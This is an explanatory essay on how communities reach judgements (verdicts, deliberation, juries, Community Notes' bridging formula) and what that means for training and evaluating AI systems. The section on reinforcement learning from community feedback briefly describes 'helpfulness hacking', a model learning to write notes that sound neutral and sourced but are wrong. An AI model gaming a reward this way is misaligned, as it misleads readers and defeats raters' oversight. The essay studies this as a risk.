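Most consensus methods combine individuals' judgements using a formula that a developer chose. A community can also reach a judgement of its own, as when a jury returns a verdict or a forum enforces a rule. This judgement can differ from what the members want individually, so a developer could measure everyone's preferences perfectly and still get the community's judgement wrong.

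### A rule that most members dislike

Suppose a knitting forum with 100 members has a rule against advertising your own shop. The members adopted it in a vote last year and accept that it binds them until the next vote, but 60 of them have come to dislike it. Someone posts a link to their shop, and a developer building a moderation tool wants to know whether the post should stay up. The developer could measure four things:

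- preferences, or what each member personally wants: 60 would keep the post and 40 would remove it
- predictions of what the community would decide: all 100 know the rule and expect the forum to remove the post
- a tally, or the sum of many people's ratings: if everyone rates by preference, the post stays up by 60 votes to 40
- the verdict that the community reaches by its own procedure: the moderators apply the rule and remove the post

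A vague question can mix preferences with predictions. If the developer asks only whether the post is acceptable, half of the 60 respondents might give their own preference while the other half apply the forum's rule. The resulting 30% in favour of keeping the post would measure neither what members want nor what they expect the forum to do.

| | Preference | Prediction | Tally | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
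| Membership | Anyone the developer hires | Anyone who knows the community | Whoever rated the item | Members, or people they authorise |
| Shared norms | Optional | The annotator tries to apply them | Count only if individuals applied them | Binding |
| Discussion | None | None | None | Often required |
| Reasons | Rarely recorded | Rarely recorded | Lost in the total | Often published |
| Accountability | None | Others can check it against the real verdict | Lies with the developer, who chose the annotators and the formula | Members can appeal or change the rule |

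A community can reach a verdict by counting votes, as the forum did for its rule. Last year's vote produced a verdict because the members had decided beforehand who could vote and had agreed to follow the result. Coyne distinguishes a prediction, which is evidence about a community, from a verdict, which has authority over its members. The forum's moderation tool should follow the verdict, but a tool that suggests which rules to reconsider should use members' preferences.

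### When a group talks before it judges

Discussion is the easiest of these differences to study, because researchers can ask the same people to judge something alone and then together. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a study in which twelve Montréal residents rated images of 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They then discussed the same streets in three small groups, and each group recorded a collective rating. In several cases people reinterpreted a criterion, noticed something new in the image or changed their minds, so the group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones.

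*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) gives an example from these sessions. Before discussion, six sets of participants rated the inclusivity of Vivian Avenue at 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7 out of 4, an average of 2.07. After discussion, the rating was 2.6, higher than five of the six earlier ratings. If the other five were weighted equally, the highest rating would need about 64% of the weight for the average to reach 2.6. The researchers also tried an algorithm that gives more weight to ratings far from the current consensus, but it reached only 2.20.

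Discussion cleared up factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had a ramp, but conflicts of values remained. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the same project, reports that discussion brought people closer to agreement on some criteria, while others remained contested. Three small groups can't show how often discussion changes a judgement, or in which direction. Everyone who discussed the streets also looked at them a second time, so some ratings might have changed without the discussion.

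In the same project, residents compared an image generator's output before and after DPO training on local preferences, and they could answer "neutral". They did so in 1,100 of the 2,100 comparisons. The trained model won 70% of the remaining comparisons, but that is only a third of the total, so reporting the 70% alone would leave out how often residents expressed no preference. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral answers as a reason to review how a city uses such images, although some residents may have answered "neutral" just because they were tired.

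### Which disagreements discussion resolves

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that separated the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering a label. Online workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After labelling alone, 316 workers were assigned to discuss contested cases by text chat, in groups of three with one dissenter. After two rounds, each person privately chose a final label or called the case irresolvable. Two smaller sets of workers reconsidered their labels without discussion, and one set saw how others had voted.

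On sentences with a known answer, labels became significantly more accurate only among workers who had talked, not among those who just saw that others disagreed. The two comparison groups had only 26 and 24 workers, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from reconsidering without discussion.

The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved if everyone ended with the same label. They estimated how the chance of resolution depended on what the group thought had caused the disagreement. If every member blamed personal taste, the odds of resolution were about a ninth (exp(−2.16)) of the odds if nobody did. Unclear definitions and contradictory evidence each reduced the odds to slightly under a quarter. Once the analysis accounted for these causes, workers were no less likely to resolve disputes about sarcasm than disputes about facts.

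This fits the Montréal finding that facts are easier to settle than values. But the workers named these causes after the discussion, so a group may have called the case a matter of taste because it had failed to agree. The workers could also earn a bonus if everyone chose the correct answer, which gave them a reason to agree.

Discussion also takes time, and it may not help if people disagree because they lack information. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore first separates two problems. An item is ambiguous if each person is unsure how to rate it, and contested if people are sure but choose different ratings. Ambiguous items get more context, while annotators discuss the contested ones and write new guidelines from what they decide.

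Chen and Zhang tested this on ratings of word-pair similarity and comment toxicity. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the most contested tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. Part of these drops could be due to chance, because items with extreme scores tend to move closer to the average when people rate them again.

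Giving every item more context slightly increased disagreement, by 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Someone unsure about a comment may become certain after reading the post it replied to, but others may be just as certain of the opposite. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem reduced both ambiguity and disagreement among the treated items. Across all items, including those that needed no remedy, the improvement was not statistically significant.

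Under these guidelines, annotators apply a rubric instead of giving their own opinions. When annotators write a rule together and then apply it, they do something that communities do and that can't be achieved by counting individual ratings. However, the rule binds only the people working on that dataset.

### Whether juries repeat their decisions

A verdict seems arbitrary if the same jury would decide the same kind of case differently next time. There is reason to expect such inconsistency, because the first person to speak may sway the others. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested for it in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing the pseudonyms that jurors saw, so that the same people could judge a similar case without realising they had deliberated together before.

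Juries turned out to be as consistent as individuals, partly because of group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens the opinion that most members already held. If seven of twelve jurors lean towards removing a comment, and discussion always strengthens the majority view, the jury will remove it every time. This consistency doesn't make the decision more accurate or fairer to the other five jurors.

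Hu and colleagues also found that combining a group's views without deliberation made decisions less consistent. This is a reason for caution about jury learning, which simulates a jury without discussion. The median of its predicted ratings may be a good estimate of what the jurors think separately, but a real jury could reach a different verdict after deliberating.

Polarisation may depend on the procedure. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups that had started two against one adopted the majority's label about half the time. They took this as evidence against groupthink, which workers may have avoided because they gave their final labels privately and could call a case irresolvable. But the test counted unresolved cases together with wins for the minority, so the result would have been the same if half the cases had stayed unresolved and the minority had never won.

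### How Community Notes finds agreement

Juries are too slow to judge every post on a social media platform. Community Notes replaces discussion with a formula. X launched the system in 2021, and by mid-2025 Meta had adopted a version, YouTube was testing one and TikTok was introducing another. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a form of bridging.

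Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core. The predicted rating that user u gives note n is

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The viewpoint factor f_u places the rater on a scale, and f_n measures how much the note appeals to one end of that scale. Their product is positive if the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative if it doesn't. The note's intercept, i_n, accounts for what remains and serves as its helpfulness score.

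The algorithm starts from a large table of who gave which rating to which note, with no labels for which raters are on the left or the right. It searches for the values of all these terms that best reproduce the table. Raters who consistently agree with each other end up with similar factors.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. If we count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and ignore μ and i_u, the formula predicts an approval of i_n + f_n on the larger side and i_n − f_n on the smaller one. Note A gets approval from everyone on the larger side and nobody on the smaller one, so

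i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0,

which gives an intercept of 0.50 and a factor of 0.50. Note B gets 70% approval from each side, so its intercept is 0.70 and its factor is 0.

| | Approval, 80 raters | Approval, 20 raters | Average rating | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A tally would choose A, but Community Notes chooses B. In this example the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' approval, regardless of their sizes, so one vote from the smaller side counts as much as four from the larger. This resembles reweighting groups but needs no demographic data. It is less strict than max-min, because a note with 100% approval from one side and 45% from the other would have an intercept of 0.725 and beat B.

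### What happens when only one side has rated

A note's early ratings often come mostly from one side. Suppose every rater so far has a factor of +1 and calls the note helpful. The ratings then show only that i_n + f_n is about 1. The note might be helpful to everyone (i_n = 1, f_n = 0) or might appeal only to that side (i_n = 0, f_n = 1).

The algorithm settles this by penalising large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that it adds 0.15 times the square of each intercept to the error it minimises, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty for making the two terms add up to 1 is therefore smallest when i_n is about 1/6 and f_n is about 5/6. The note scores only 0.17 despite unanimous approval, and its score can rise much further only if people with the opposite viewpoint also approve.

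Community Notes estimates how much raters' viewpoints explain their ratings and leaves that part out of a note's score. A distributional preference model instead includes the spread of opinion in its output. Readers who see note B don't learn that 30% of raters on each side found it unhelpful.

The algorithm also uses only one scale of viewpoints, because its designers wanted to avoid overfitting. Suppose a note gives bad medical advice, and the only raters who notice are the 10% who work in medicine. If those raters are spread evenly across the scale, the note still gets 90% approval on both sides and an intercept of 0.90. Bridging protects people on the smaller side of the main division, but not a minority whose disagreement is unrelated to that division.

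### Notes that lose their status

Raters can keep voting on a Community Note after X has displayed it, unlike a jury, whose work ends with its verdict. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to mid-2024. Only 10% of the notes ever qualified for display, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential or left-leaning authors.

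The number of ratings rose sharply after a note appeared. Raters whose past votes resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those whose past votes opposed the writer's became more negative. If this changes note B's approval from 70% on both sides to 90% on the larger side and 30% on the smaller one, its average rating rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but its intercept falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The note could then disappear even though more people approve of it.

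Chuai and colleagues used counterfactual analyses to estimate what would have happened without this polarisation. They conclude that opposing raters' reactions contributed substantially to the losses, and regard this as a weakness of the system. However, some of the lost notes may have been rightly removed. X displays a note once its score is high enough, so some notes qualify because their first raters happened to be unusually favourable, and later votes correct the mistake. The 30.2% doesn't show how many of the lost notes were accurate.

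The data end in 2024, so the rate may have changed since then. The study still shows that publishing a judgement can change how people judge the same text, which rarely matters for annotators because they don't usually see the result of their votes. Leaving voting open indefinitely lets people correct errors, but it also gives organised opponents more time to overturn a sound decision.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

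Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using these ratings to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Both people and models would write notes, but only people would rate them. A preference model predicts how different types of raters would judge a draft, and the reward is the intercept that these predicted ratings would produce. With the two notes above, a reward based on the average rating would train the model to write notes like A, while RLCF would train it to write notes like B.

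This makes bridging part of training. The researchers acknowledge several risks, including "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Agreement between opposing sides doesn't protect against this if both sides believe the same falsehood or can't check the evidence. The researchers suggest having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters see its weaknesses before they vote.

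A model could also converge on bland notes that nobody objects to. The proposed remedy is to reward originality as well as the predicted score, though a developer would then have to decide how much approval to give up for originality. Models could also produce more notes than people have time to rate. Grouping near-identical notes and reusing approved ones on similar posts would reduce the number people have to rate. Human writers might lose interest if the project no longer feels like theirs.

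RLCF's reward is a predicted bridging score, not a judgement that any group has made. This matters less in the proposal, because people still rate every new note before X displays it. If a developer used the same reward to train a chatbot, no diverse crowd would rate each answer before the user read it, so errors in the preference model would reach users directly.

### The same name for learning from citations

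Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the name RLCF for a different method, in which the community is scientists and the feedback is citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a model to pick the paper with more citations. A version with 30 billion parameters was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They then rewarded a second model for research ideas that the first model preferred.

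A citation count is a tally in the terms used here, although Tong and colleagues call it a "community verdict". Nobody asks the scientists for a judgement, and a paper can collect citations from people who are criticising it. The count also takes no account of bridging. Suppose paper A gets 80 citations from one school of thought and none from its rival, while paper B gets 56 from the first school and 14 from the second. A wins by 80 citations to 70, although only B has influenced both schools.

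Scientists do resemble a community in other ways, because they share standards of evidence, give reasons in print and know one another's work. Two people who rate the same note on X may have nothing in common. Citations therefore come from a group with stronger shared norms, but they are less useful than note ratings for judging whether the group's members agree.

### Predicting what a community prefers

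A developer could also ask a model to predict a community's judgement directly. Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 language models on this in *CommunityBench*, using data from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a community's profile and a post, and had to pick which of about four comments the community preferred. It also had to predict how preferences were divided, write a reply in the community's style, and identify which community a set of preferences came from.

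The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones, and better when given past conversations instead of a summary. GPT-4o identified the right community from a list of candidates 84% of the time, so recognising a community seems easier than predicting what it will like. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

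Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Reddit reports only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes (67% approval) or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes (51%). Lin and Wei estimate the missing counts from the share of upvotes on the whole post, which introduces error.

Even exact vote counts would include votes from visitors who don't know the rules. If the knitting forum were on Reddit, its members could vote a shop link to the top before a moderator removed it. A model trained on the votes would correctly learn that the community likes such posts, but it would moderate the forum poorly. To learn the community's verdicts, the model would need records of what moderators removed and why.

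### Whether a crowd of raters is a community

Li and colleagues base the legitimacy of Community Notes on "a community of diverse human raters". One could doubt that these raters form a community, because according to the theory behind CommunityBench, groups stay together through a shared identity or personal bonds. Raters on X judge notes separately, without deliberating, and don't need to know one another. The only reasons they give are optional tags such as "Argumentative or biased language".

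Contributors who rate notes have more in common than annotators on a typical dataset. They joined voluntarily, they apply a shared standard of helpfulness, and their ratings determine which notes the public sees. Li and colleagues worry that human writers could lose their sense of ownership, which implies that some writers feel it now.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. Bridging corrects for an imbalance between the two sides among raters, but not for the absence of people who never sign up. If only committed partisans volunteer, an intercept of 0.70 reflects only partisans' ratings. A note that satisfies both extremes seems likely to satisfy people in between when the dispute is about politics, but less likely to satisfy the missing people when they are the ones the post is about.

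Community Notes is only partly accountable. X has published the algorithm, so outsiders such as Chuai and colleagues can reproduce the scores and show where the system fails. But the company chooses the formula, which determines how much agreement a note needs. Community Notes is therefore best understood as a tally of ratings with a bridging rule, though the platform gives the result some of the authority of a verdict.

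*The urban right to AI* describes a fuller procedure that a city could follow when it uses AI to assess its streets. A standing panel of 12 to 18 residents, most of them chosen to reflect the population, would meet every three months. City staff could advise but not vote. The panel would record disagreements it couldn't resolve and could recommend pausing or withdrawing a system. A council committee would approve major uses, and an independent office would hear appeals.

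No city has yet shown that such a panel works. It would be expensive, and its members would need enough power that officials couldn't ignore them. The knitting forum could do something similar cheaply, since its members already vote on their rules and could also vote on how the moderation tool applies them. A general chatbot serves thousands of communities whose rules conflict, so no single panel's verdict could bind all of them.
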